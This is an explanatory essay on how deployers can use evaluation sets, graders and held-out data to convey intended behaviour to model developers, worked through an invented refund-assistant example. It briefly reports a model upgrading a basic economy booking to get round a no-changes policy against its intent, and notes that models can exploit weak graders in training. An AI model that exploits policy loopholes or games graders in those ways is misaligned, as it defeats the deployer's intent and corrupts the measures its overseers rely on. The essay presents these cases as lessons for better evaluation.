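# Evaluation sets as a way for deployers to tell model developers what behaviour they want

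## Deployers, developers and the data that passes between them

An evaluation set, or "eval", is a collection of test cases for an AI system together with a way of grading the system's answers. Companies that build products on language models use evaluation sets to check whether a model does what the product needs. A company can also give its set to the firm that trains the model, hoping the next version will do better on it. The firm can then learn from the set what the company wants the model to do.

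A developer is a firm, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains a model and decides what goes into the next version. A deployer, such as a bank with a chat assistant or a shop that automates its returns, builds a product or service on a model that someone else trained. Many deployers never hold a copy of the model. Their software sends text to the developer's servers through an API (a programming interface) and receives the model's answer.

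Company documents and laws use other words for these roles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls the deployer an "operator". OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec (2025), uses "developer" for the API customer, so a "developer instruction" there comes from the deployer. The EU's AI Act divides the roles differently. It defines a "provider" as one that develops a system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, and a "deployer" as any organisation or professional using an AI system under its own authority (European Commission, *Article 3*). A retailer that builds a refund assistant on Claude and runs it under its own brand could be both.

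Askell and colleagues compare the operator to a business owner who takes on a worker from a staffing agency, whose rules of conduct take priority over the owner's. The agency knows its worker's general training but has no experience of the owner's business. In one of their examples, an airline instructs the model not to discuss the weather, even if a customer asks. To an outsider this looks like withholding useful information, but the airline has an obvious reason for the rule, since a customer might take a remark about storms as an official statement about delays.

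A developer can train a model to read an order record and write a polite reply, but only the retailer that deploys it knows the retailer's refund rules. For example, the retailer might take back opened headphones but not opened earbuds, and require any refund above a certain sum to go to a manager. When the model gets one of these rules wrong, the shopper complains to the retailer, whose staff can compare the conversation with the policy and see the mistake. The developer sees at most a request and a reply that looks reasonable. The intended behaviour is what the retailer wants from the model in this setting, including what the model must refuse, escalate or leave alone.

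Developers largely accept this account. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) separates "frontier evals", the general tests OpenAI runs on its own models, from "contextual evals", which a business writes for one workflow or product. It concedes that the general tests cannot show everything that matters in a particular business. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, gives the job of defining success to the people closest to the product's requirements and users. Both companies sell models to the businesses they are advising, and it suits them if the customer does the testing. But NVIDIA's *Design a customer evaluation*, written for people who build tests on a customer's behalf, reaches the same conclusion, that most of the work is finding out what the customer's system is supposed to do.

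Deployers may know what behaviour they want without having written it down. NVIDIA warns that customers often have no real evaluation set, or have one with incomplete labels and no clear scoring method. Anthropic's *Evals for AI Agents* (2026) opens by claiming that most teams shipping AI agents cannot tell whether a new model improves their product, though it is a notice for a training session and so hardly a neutral source.

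### Evaluation sets and held-out data

An evaluation set consists of items and graders. An item is one test case, made up of an input, any documents or software tools the model needs, and the criteria for success. For a refund desk, an item might be a request that arrives on day 31 of a 30-day return period. A grader decides whether the answer passes. A program that checks whether money left the account is fast and cheap, but it may reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Another language model can judge tone or completeness against a rubric (a written list of criteria), though Anthropic cautions that its judgments vary and need checking against human ones. A human expert can also grade answers, but this costs more.

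The simplest score is the share of items that pass. Because a model may answer the same input differently each time, testers run each item repeatedly, and the score depends on how they combine the runs. In Anthropic's example, a model that succeeds in 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). The 42% figure is more relevant to a retailer whose customers expect the same treatment at every visit.

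A score is useful only if it predicts how the model will handle cases nobody has tried yet, so machine learning has long divided its data into training and test sets. Training data are the examples or rewards that change a model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Test data stay out of training. Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls this split the "one simple trick" that the field depends on.

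A program could store a thousand past refund requests with the correct decision for each and get all thousand right, without having any rule for request 1,001. Its perfect score would be no evidence of how it would handle the next one. A tester can avoid this problem by using items that played no part in building the program. If the tester draws *n* of them at random from the cases the product will meet, the share that pass is an unbiased estimate of the true pass rate *p*, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 50 items and a true rate of 80%, the standard error is about 5.7 percentage points, so a tester using a set of this size can detect a large difference between two models but will usually miss a small one. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 items for products so early in development that each change has a large effect.

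Model builders use a further portion of the data, the validation data, to make choices that do not alter the weights directly, such as which of five candidate versions to release. The version that scores best on the validation items does so partly by luck, so its score on them tends to be too high, and the builders need test items that they used neither for training nor for this choice. The AI Act makes the same distinction. In the European Commission's text, validation data are for evaluating a trained system and tuning its learning process, while testing data are for an "independent evaluation" before the system reaches the market.

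A held-out set is a set of items that builders keep out of training so they can use it for testing. A deployer's private evaluation set is held out almost by accident, because the retailer wrote the items and the developer never had them. Once the retailer runs the items through the API, they reach the developer's servers, and keeping them out of training then depends on the contract and on how the developer handles the data. If the items get into training data, a problem known as contamination, a high score may mean only that the model was trained on the answers.

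### How a deployer can convey what it wants

An evaluation set is one of several means that a deployer has for conveying intended behaviour:

- A system prompt is a standing instruction that the deployer's software sends to the model along with each conversation.
- A written specification describes the intended behaviour in prose, for the developer's staff to read.
- Complaints and ratings, such as a thumbs-down on a reply, point to particular answers that somebody disliked.
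- Usage logs record what people really asked and what the model really answered.
- Fine-tuning data are examples or rewards with which a deployer has a model trained further for its own use.
- An evaluation set supplies test inputs together with graders that separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

Two of these, system prompts and fine-tuning, can work without the developer's researchers learning anything. A system prompt acts on the model only at the moment of use. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's models should obey it unless it conflicts with one of OpenAI's overriding rules, but it doesn't change the general training of the next model. Fine-tuning does change weights, but only in the deployer's version. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* treat fine-tuning material as the customer's content and allow its use only to produce or validate the customer's fine-tuned models. OpenAI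 is also phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. According to its retirement schedule, organisations new to the service lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

A written specification can reach the developer's staff, but Anthropic observes that two engineers can read the same one and come away with different ideas about the edge cases. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that even the highest-scoring models did not fully comply with their own providers' published guidelines in an automated audit. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the audit relied on automated judges whose calibration still needed work. Still, models seem unlikely to follow a retailer's specification more closely than the developer's own.

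Complaints and logs have the advantage of coming from real use. OpenAI's *AI in the Enterprise* assures business customers that their feedback "shapes future products and models". But in Anthropic's experience, feedback is sparse, leans towards severe problems and rarely comes with a reason. Logs are plentiful, but a developer reading a thousand refund conversations would see what the model did and have to guess which outcomes the retailer approved of. A good evaluation set includes that judgement in its graders.

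### The default against training on business data

Developers also cannot use the logs freely. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". Customer content covers everything the customer and its users send to the model and everything the model returns, and it is also the customer's confidential information. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* similarly commits the company not to train on data from the API or from the business, education and healthcare versions of ChatGPT unless the customer opts in. For consumer accounts, by contrast, Anthropic's *Data usage* page says that people on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether the company may use their data, and that it trains new models on the data when the setting is on.

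Developers do not always have access to deployers' data. For example, under Anthropic's service terms, Anthropic has no access to the inputs or outputs of deployers who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. The exception is a class of "Covered Models", for which Anthropic may keep the data and review it for safety.

These terms protect deployers, and few businesses would send customer records to a developer without them. They also cut developers off from much of the evidence about how their models perform in paid work. OpenAI lists the sources of its training data as public material on the internet, data from partnerships with third parties, and information that its own researchers provide or generate. A retailer's refund desk traffic is not included in any of these unless the retailer agrees to share it. Developers have partial substitutes. *Toward a public science of model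 behavior* describes how OpenAI builds test scenarios from user traffic after removing identifying details, and Anthropic's staff use the company's own products. Neither tells a developer what the retailer thought of a particular answer. NVIDIA describes the ideal as a year of a customer's real traffic with the exact inputs, the labels and the scoring logic, and adds that this almost never happens.

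Deployers can lift the restriction. Anthropic has an opt-in partner programme, and OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes separate settings for each kind of data, which are all off until the account's owner turns them on. OpenAI asks customers who share data to leave out confidential and proprietary material, which for many businesses would include the rules that make their case unusual.

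An evaluation set fits awkwardly into these contracts. If the retailer runs its items through Anthropic's API to obtain a score, the items are inputs and the ban on training covers them. If it emails the same file to Anthropic with a note about what the model gets wrong, the file may count as feedback, which a separate clause in Anthropic's commercial terms lets Anthropic use without obligation to the customer. The retailer could mark the file confidential, which would count against Anthropic being free to use it. A prudent deployer would agree in writing with the developer on how the set may be used before sending it.

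### Measuring and instructing

Anthropic's January 2026 guide contains the best-known statement of the idea that evaluation sets can convey knowledge as well as measure performance. Anthropic wrote that evals can become the "highest-bandwidth communication channel between product and research teams" because they define metrics that researchers can optimise against. This is consistent with the company's experience with Claude Code, its programming agent. The team began with feedback from employees and outside users, then added evals for narrow matters such as concision and later for harder ones such as over-engineering. It found that these evals helped to focus the joint work of product and research staff.

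The remark describes teams, however, and both Claude Code teams work for the company that trains the model. A researcher who does not understand an item can ask the colleague who wrote it, and nobody has to negotiate over who may see the file. When two companies are involved, the retailer may not want to share its refund rules, and the developer has thousands of other customers, some of whom want the opposite behaviour. Anthropic's experience makes it plausible that a channel between companies could work, but it is not evidence that one does.

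Much depends on whether developers can also use a set written for measurement to learn what behaviour the deployer wants. A developer who sees only a score of 70 out of 100 can tell that something is wrong. To fix the problem, the developer needs to work out from the items and graders what the retailer wanted in the 30 failures, and what it would want in cases the set does not include.

The other difficulty is that using the set to tell the developer what the retailer wants may make it less useful for testing the result. The same file can be validation data or test data, depending on how people use it. If the developer chooses its next model partly by its score on the retailer's items, those items have served as validation data, and the chosen model's score is no longer independent evidence that the refund desk will run well. Training on the items directly would make the score even less reliable.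 The retailer could share half of its set and keep the other half for its own checks, but the developer would then have less to learn from.

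## What an evaluation set can say about intended behaviour

A deployer that writes an evaluation set is also writing a specification. OpenAI's guide *Working with evals* compares writing an eval to behaviour-driven development, in which programmers specify how a program should behave before they build it. The specification is always incomplete, because the deployer writes a few hundred cases and the product will have to handle many thousands.

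### An invented example: a refund assistant

The example below is invented, though it borrows its structure from a refund task in Anthropic's January 2026 guide. A retailer runs an assistant that may pay refunds of up to $100 once it has checked the shopper's identity. It must pass larger claims to a member of staff. The retailer draws 400 requests at random from a month of real conversations, removes personal details, and turns each one into an item:

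- 240 are valid claims for $100 or less, which the assistant should pay.
- 20 are valid claims for more than $100, which it should pass to staff.
- 80 are claims that the returns policy rules out, which it should refuse.
- 60 are questions, such as when a refund will arrive, which need an answer but no change to any record.

Each item comes with a small copy of the order database and the tools the assistant would have in real use, and a second language model plays the shopper. Three of the items look like this:

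| Item | Database state (weight 0.60) | Required tool call (0.25) | Tone rubric (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened headphones, $64, day 12 of a 30-day return period | One refund of $64 to the original card, and no other change | Identity check before the refund | Confirms the amount; gives a payment date; is courteous |
| Coffee machine, $240, broken on arrival | No refund, and one new ticket in the staff queue | Identity check before the ticket | Explains that a person will decide; promises no outcome; is courteous |
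| Opened earbuds, $35, angry shopper | No change | Policy look-up before the refusal | Gives the reason; offers no exception; is courteous |

Programs check the database and the tool calls. A language model answers the three yes-or-no questions in the tone rubric, each worth 0.05. An attempt passes if it scores 0.80 or more. The retailer runs every item three times and passes it only if all three attempts pass. Each claim above $100 counts five times as much as any other item. The retailer will adopt a new model if it earns 95% of the weighted total and passes every claim above $100.

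### What each part conveys

The inputs show a developer what shoppers ask for and how often. They show that 60% of requests are small, valid claims, that only 5% exceed the limit, and that shoppers forget order numbers or ask about two purchases at once. None of this is in the retailer's returns policy. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft benchmark of 507 business tasks in which the simulated customer withholds some facts until the agent asks for them. Such items also show a developer which questions the assistant should ask.

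The graders in an evaluation set determine what counts as correct behaviour. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests customer-service agents in an imaginary shop and airline, popularised grading by the final state of a database. Graders check the database because an assistant can announce a refund without making one. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after valid changes to the records, so neither a polite closing message nor a working tool call was good evidence that the agent had done the job. Their refund checks also require that no unrelated customer or item record has changed.

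A tool-call grader can check for steps that leave no trace in the database. A $64 refund is recorded the same way whether or not the assistant checked who was asking, so the retailer has to test for the identity check separately. Anthropic warns against checking for exact sequences of steps, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designer did not foresee. The retailer should therefore require only the steps it needs for their own sake. If it also required the assistant to open the order before the policy, a developer might mistake a clerk's habit for a company rule.

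Weights and pass marks show a deployer's priorities. An assistant that handles a claim correctly but fails every question about tone scores 0.85 and passes. One that does everything well except the identity check scores 0.75 and fails. The developer can infer that the retailer will tolerate curtness but not a missing identity check. If the retailer lowered the pass mark to 0.70, the assistant without the identity check would pass, and the developer could reasonably conclude that the check was optional. A deployer may well choose the pass mark without much thought, even though a good deal of policy depends on it.

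The weights between items work the same way. With equal weights, the 20 large claims would make up 5% of the score, and an assistant that wrongly paid all of them could still score 95%. Counting each one five times raises their share to 100 points out of 480, or about 21%. Even then, an assistant could mishandle four of the 20 and score 95.8%, so the retailer also requires that none of the 20 fail. Anthropic describes weighted scoring, scoring in which every grader must pass, and hybrids of the two. Li and colleagues chose the strict version, in which an attempt scores zero unless every check succeeds. Strict scoring makes it clear what counts as finished work, but it hides near misses. Anthropic therefore recommends partial credit, because a support agent that diagnoses the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails at once.

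The rule about three attempts shows how much inconsistency the retailer will accept. An assistant that succeeds on 75% of attempts would pass all three about 42% of the time, but would succeed at least once about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Counting "at least one success" is sensible for a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, but a shopper with a refund claim gets only one answer.

Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once but only 10.93% every time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20. If Claude had had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have completed almost none of them in all 20 attempts, since 0.665²⁰ is about 0.03%. Claude was evidently dependable on nearly half of the tasks and succeeded about 36% of the time on the others. A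 developer would need the results for each task to see which ones Claude was unreliable on.

### Rules that the items leave open

Many different rules can produce the same results on a finite set of items. Suppose the retailer's small claims go up to $92 and its large claims start at $135. An assistant with a limit of $130 would pass every item. If the large claims all happened to be for furniture or kitchen appliances and the small ones were not, an assistant that had no limit but sent every claim for such goods to staff would also pass. The items also don't show what should happen when a shopper wants $80 back on each of two orders. The retailer can rule out some of these readings by adding claims for $99, $100 and $101, but it can only write items against wrong rules it has thought of.

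A perfect score on a small number of items also gives limited assurance. Suppose the assistant passes all 20 large-claim items, and these are a random sample of large claims. If it mishandles a fraction *f* of all large claims, the chance of 20 passes is (1 − *f*)²⁰, which is still 5% when *f* is about 14%. At 95% confidence, the retailer therefore cannot rule out that the assistant mishandles up to about 14% of large claims. Lowering this bound to 1% would require about 300 such items, all passed. Running the same 20 items 15 times each would not be enough, because the 300 results would cover only 20 situations.

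Machine-learning researchers call the general problem underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, they compared models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training. The models had nearly equal test scores, but some behaved very differently under stress tests, which probe for a particular required behaviour.

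D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test that a deployer could use. The retailer could break its score down by product type to see whether the assistant does worse on furniture. It could test requests from the weeks after Christmas, when shoppers return gifts they did not buy. It could also write pairs of items that differ only in the amount claimed, such as $95 and $105. A matched pair gives the developer the most precise information, because only the amount can explain a difference in the correct outcome.

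The systems in the 2020 study each learned one narrow task from data. A language model at a refund desk already has general knowledge, so it can fill some gaps sensibly by itself. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three jobs (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for a job. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This figure was highest for formatting requirements, at 70.7%, and was 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances. The models tested (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3) are now old, and the stronger ones guessed better, so current models probably do better still. But the refund limit is a conditional requirement,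 and a model couldn't work out from general knowledge that it is $100 rather than $150.

Yang and colleagues also found that a model update was almost twice as likely to cause a large drop in performance on an unstated requirement as on a stated one. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. Deployers who follow Anthropic's advice to build their first items from real failures may miss unstated requirements that the current model already meets. If the retailer's current model always mentions that refunds take five days, nobody complains that this information is missing, so nobody writes an item about it. The developer then has no sign that the retailer values the behaviour, and the next version may drop it. Anthropic's guide recommends keeping a separate group of "regression" items that the model already passes. In a set meant to convey intended behaviour,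 these items deserve as much attention as those built from failures.

Asking the model the same thing several times and looking for disagreement may not reveal the gaps. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found that models' answers to programming tasks varied more on average when the descriptions were incomplete. But for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the incomplete tasks drawn from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, ten attempts produced ten programs that did the same thing. Those programs all followed one reading of the task and gave no sign that others existed. Similarly, an assistant that wrongly applies a limit of $130 will do so every time, and will look reliable until somebody claims $120.

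### One-sided sets

If the retailer sent the developer only its 20 large claims, an assistant that passed every request to staff would get a perfect score but be useless. Anthropic met this problem when it built evals for web search in its Claude chat application. A set that tests only whether the model searches when it should can lead to a model that searches for nearly everything, so the team included both questions that need a search, such as one about the weather, and questions that do not, such as who founded Apple. The team still had to revise the prompts and the eval many times to find the right balance.

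A one-sided evaluation set does limited harm if a deployer uses it only to compare two finished models, since the deployer will probably notice if one of them never pays a refund. The risk is greater once a developer starts changing a model to raise its score, because the changes can push the model towards failures the set doesn't test for.

Items where the right action is to do nothing need special care. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses on *τ-bench*'s airline tasks. It passed 38% of them and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes, and the empty agent passed these because it left the database unchanged. In the invented refund set, a program that never replied would leave the database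 in the correct state for 140 of the 400 items, or 35%. The other two graders prevent it from passing. Without the required tool calls, it could not score more than 0.75 on any item, however highly the judge of tone rated it.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two properties that a deployer can check before handing over an evaluation set. A set has task validity if a model can succeed only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity if a passing grade means the model did the task. Of the ten popular AI agent benchmarks they examined, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. Specialists built these benchmarks for public use, so a retailer writing its first set is unlikely to do better without help. Models can also learn to exploit weak graders during training, which is a problem for the developer to handle.

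### The flight-booking case

A grader can also reject an answer that is arguably better than the one its writer had in mind. Anthropic reports such a case from *τ²-bench*, the successor to *τ-bench*. A passenger asked to change a basic economy booking, which the airline's policy did not allow, and the rubric required the agent to refuse. But the policy did allow passengers to upgrade their cabin, and it allowed flight changes in the higher cabins, so Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the passenger and then changed the flight. In other attempts it cancelled the booking and made a new one. The grader marked both approaches as failures.

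Anthropic has given two accounts of this episode. The January 2026 guide presents it as a creative solution that was better for the user but that a fixed test could not recognise. Anthropic is less sure in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a technical report on the model, which describes the outcome as one "the policy was designed to prevent" and the behaviour as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. Anthropic found that the model stopped doing this when the wording made clear that the airline wanted to prevent any route to a change. The model scored 70.1% on the original airline tasks and 87.8% on a version that corrected this and several other faults.

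The deployer here is the airline, which sells cheap tickets on the condition that passengers cannot change them, so an answer that is better for the passenger may be worse for the airline. Judged by the airline's interests, the grader was right and the policy was badly written. A developer with only the item and the failed attempt could not have known this, and could reasonably have trained the model to refuse or dismissed the item as faulty. The same question could arise if the refund assistant split a $160 claim into two payments of $80. The retailer can easily prevent the confusion by adding a sentence to each item that explains the purpose of the rule, for example that a person must look at any loss above $100 in case of fraud.

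### Building a set for a customer

Deployers don't always write their own sets. When an outside builder does the job, NVIDIA's guide recommends trying to get three things from the customer at the start:

- The raw inputs, exactly as the customer's software sends them to the model. These show how the prompts are built and what the software adds before the model sees the request. If the customer can only supply another format, the builder should convert it and ask the customer to verify the result.
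- The scoring logic, meaning how the customer decides whether an answer is good. If the customer will not share its labels, the builder can write new ones and ask the customer to audit and approve them.
- Time to understand how people use the product, including what they expect and which failures do real damage to the business.

NVIDIA also tells builders not to tidy the data. If the customer's product feeds the model badly scraped documents or clumsy prompts, the eval should contain them too. The set is meant to predict how the model will do in this product, and a model that does well on clean documents may do badly on documents full of stray menu text. For the same reason, NVIDIA advises against filling the set with synthetic examples. A builder who cleaned up the refund requests would remove the misspelt order numbers, and the developer would not learn that the assistant has to handle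 them.

Anthropic recommends tasks so clear that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, which seems to conflict with the other guide. A deployer can follow both by using messy inputs with clear success criteria. For example, an angry, misspelt message about earbuds is a good item as long as everyone at the retailer agrees that the answer is no.

A set that matches real use can also contain too few rare but important cases, a problem NVIDIA's guide does not resolve. The retailer drew its items at random, so only 20 concern large claims, too few to convey much about the rule that matters most. If it adds 280 more, the developer can no longer tell from the set how common such claims are. The retailer could keep the random sample intact and supply the extra claims as a separate, labelled group.

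NVIDIA warns builders not to assume that a set is good because it came from the customer. If ten samples share one failure pattern, the product may often fail that way, or someone may have over-sampled a known problem. A developer that assumed the samples were representative could spend its effort on a rare fault. Errors in public benchmarks suggest that the warning deserves attention. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a leaderboard for AI agents, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, including wrong answer keys and contradictions in the policy.

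OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that OpenAI had itself recommended after finding faults in an older one. Investigators using AI agents judged 27.4% of the 731 tasks to be broken, and human engineers put the figure at 34.1%. The faults fell into four groups, all of which could occur in a deployer's set:

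- Overly strict tests demand details that the task never mentioned. The refund equivalent is a grader that accepts "refund issued" but not "I've refunded you".
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the grader enforces, such as an internal rule about gift cards that appears nowhere in the policy given to the assistant.
- Low-coverage tests let incomplete work pass, as when a grader confirms that a refund exists but not that it went to the right card.
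- Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour, as an out-of-date policy with a limit of $150 would.

A developer that changes a model to satisfy a faulty item trains it to behave in a way the deployer never wanted. Auditing therefore matters more for a set that will guide changes than for one that only ranks models. OpenAI notes that AI models now make such checks much easier. In the refund case, they could flag an item that contradicts the policy, but only the retailer could say which was correct.

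### How well tests and rubrics capture what experts want

Even a careful deployer may be unable to write down everything it wants in advance. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine industry practitioners use a tool for building graders. The participants needed criteria to grade the model's answers, but grading led them to change those criteria, and some went back to revise earlier grades. The researchers called this "criteria drift". The study was small, but it implies that a retailer should grade a batch of real answers before settling its rubric. It also suggests that the rubric will become outdated, since a new model will give kinds of answers that nobody at the retailer has yet considered.

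The gap between passing a test and satisfying an expert is easiest to measure in software, where maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written code changes, most of which had passed a benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of a comparison group of human-written changes that the projects had already merged, so METR adjusted its results for this strictness. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes broke other code or did not fix the problem, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

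METR cautions that the AI agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be smaller for current models. Still, the tests didn't cover some things the maintainers cared about, such as style, and a developer working only from the tests could not have learned about them.

Rubrics can cover some of what automated tests miss, but it matters who writes them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to pick which of two answers people preferred. DeepSeek-v3.2 chose correctly 57.8% of the time with a rubric it had written itself and 84.9% of the time with one written by human annotators. The other six models in the comparison gained 22 to 28 percentage points from the human rubrics. The pairs were deliberately hard, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary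 material.

The models' rubrics tended to miss unstated requirements. In one example, a user asked what 120,000 would earn in savings over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded one that assumed 3% and calculated correctly. A retailer that lets a model draft its rubric is therefore likely to get one that covers its written policy but omits the unwritten requirements the evaluation set was meant to convey.

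Zhang and colleagues found that, even with the human rubrics, model judges sometimes noted that an answer had failed a compulsory criterion but preferred it anyway because its explanation was better. A deployer can reduce this risk by having the judge answer only yes-or-no questions and using a program to apply the weights, as the retailer does. The judge's yes-or-no answers can still be too lenient. In *ResearchQA* (2025), experts rated a rubric criterion as completely covered 12.3% of the time, compared with 26.0% for GPT-4.1-mini.

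Some qualities may be impossible to list as criteria. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares rubrics with direct preferences between pieces of legal work, suggests that experienced lawyers recognise persuasive force or strategic judgement when they see it but struggle to break it into criteria beforehand. Experts also disagree with one another. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of professional work, experts from the relevant occupation agreed on which of two pieces was better 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports 71.4% agreement among experts comparing research reports, with more agreement about law and science than about the arts and daily life.

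If the retailer's managers agree about tone only 70% of the time, a developer that raises the tone score much above that level is probably fitting the assistant to one manager's taste. Two managers would seldom disagree about whether $64 had left the account. The retailer therefore has good reason to give tone a weight of only 0.15. But an assistant can then fail every tone question and still pass, so the developer has little reason to improve how the assistant speaks to shoppers, even if the retailer cares a great deal about it.

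## How a developer turns a supplied evaluation set into a changed model

Running a retailer's evaluation set on a model produces a score but doesn't change the model. The retailer benefits only if the developer acts on the result. The developer can use the scores to choose between versions of the model. It can write new training examples for skills the model's failures show it lacks. It can use the retailer's graders to reward the model during training on other inputs, or it can train the model on the evaluation items themselves. These options are ordered by how much of the set they put into the model's weights, from least to most.

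### Choosing between versions and blocking releases

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and they often train several candidates with different data or settings. A developer can run the retailer's set on each candidate and release the best one, or hold back a new model that does worse than the current one. The developer doesn't train on any of the items, so the set affects only which finished version customers get.

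Very little information passes from the evaluation set to the model this way. A choice among eight candidates conveys at most three bits (log₂ 8), as much as the answers to three yes-or-no questions, and a decision to release or hold back conveys at most one. The developer need not see the items, because the retailer could test the candidates through the API and send back eight scores. But selection cannot produce a behaviour that none of the candidates has, so if all eight ignore the $100 refund limit, the chosen model will too.

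The deployer mainly gains protection against losing behaviour it already has. Anthropic advises teams to keep running their regression items while they work on harder ones, and to move the harder items into the regression group once models pass them reliably.

Comparing two models item by item can reveal a regression that their total scores would not. Suppose the current model passes 336 of the retailer's 400 items (84%) and the new one passes 324 (81%). If the developer treats the two scores as independent, the 3-point drop has a standard error of about 2.7 points and could easily be due to chance. But suppose the new model fails 20 items that the old one passed, and passes 8 that the old one failed. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. To make this comparison, the developer needs both models' results for each item.

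The retailer can keep using the set as a test, but the scores will be biased upwards if the developer consults it many times. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated querying as one way information about a test reaches a model, along with training samples that come from the same source as the test or nearly duplicate it.

### Writing new examples for a missing skill

A developer learns much more from reading the failures than from the score alone. Anthropic has built tools for viewing transcripts, the full records of a model's attempts, and its staff regularly read transcripts to check whether the model made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 first took CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, it scored 42%. A researcher then found several faults, including a grader that had 96.124991… as the answer and rejected 96.12. With the faults fixed and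 a less restrictive set-up around the model, it scored 95%. A developer that began new training after seeing only the first score would have worked mostly on skills the model already had.

Suppose the refund assistant fails 25 of the retailer's items because it counts the 30-day return period from the day of the order, when under the policy the period starts on the day of delivery. This reason only becomes clear from reading the transcripts. A researcher might describe the missing skill as "finding which date a rule counts from". The developer's staff, or AI agents working for them, then write several hundred new tasks that need this skill, about library loans, warranties and insurance claims, with different periods and starting dates. They train the model on those tasks and run the retailer's set again.

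The developer uses only the researcher's diagnosis of the model's failures to guide training. The retailer's policy and its customers' requests stay out of the training data, which suits both the retailer and the developer's other customers. If the diagnosis is right, the retailer's assistant also improves on requests that the set didn't cover. A wrong diagnosis can waste the whole exercise. For example, if the researcher concluded that the model was bad at arithmetic with dates, the new tasks would train it in subtraction and the assistant would still count from the wrong day.

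A developer has to choose how closely the new tasks should resemble the old ones. *GDPevo* (2026) measures whether agents improve with experience of business tasks, using 24 groups that each hold five training tasks and five held-out ones. It spreads individual rules across the training tasks and combines them differently in the held-out tasks. *GDPevo* warns that if the training tasks demonstrate the exact procedure in the test, a higher score may reflect only reuse of a template. If the two have nothing in common, a flat score does not show that the agent is unable to learn. A developer that only changed the prices in the retailer's headphone claims would be producing tasks that a model could solve by reusing a template.

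Developers can also check that the new training data contains no evaluation items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including the airline and retail tasks of *τ²-bench*, to find shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The comparison did not need the reference answers or private scoring criteria, so a retailer could ask for such a check without handing over its graders.

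After this kind of work the set still measures something, but the assistant's score on it will probably rise more than its overall performance, because the developer worked on the weaknesses this set happens to reveal. If the retailer has withheld half of its 400 items from the developer, it can check whether the assistant improved on those too. With a true pass rate near 80%, the difference in pass rate between the two halves would have a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the retailer could reliably detect only a large gap.

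### Using the graders as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so that well-rewarded answers become more likely. A grader already turns an answer into a number, so it can supply the reward. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a service that the company is now phasing out, documents the process:

1. The customer uploads a file of prompts, with any reference values that the graders need, and a second file for validation.
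2. The model produces several answers to each prompt.
3. The customer's grader gives every answer a score.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The platform cycles through the prompts until the data run out or the customer stops the job. It uses the same graders as OpenAI's evals product, so a customer with a good evaluation set has already done much of the preparation for training. In the guide's example, a company wants a model to answer questions about its security policy. Half of the reward depends on whether the model chooses the right label ("yes", "no" or "needs review"), and half on another model's rating of its explanation.

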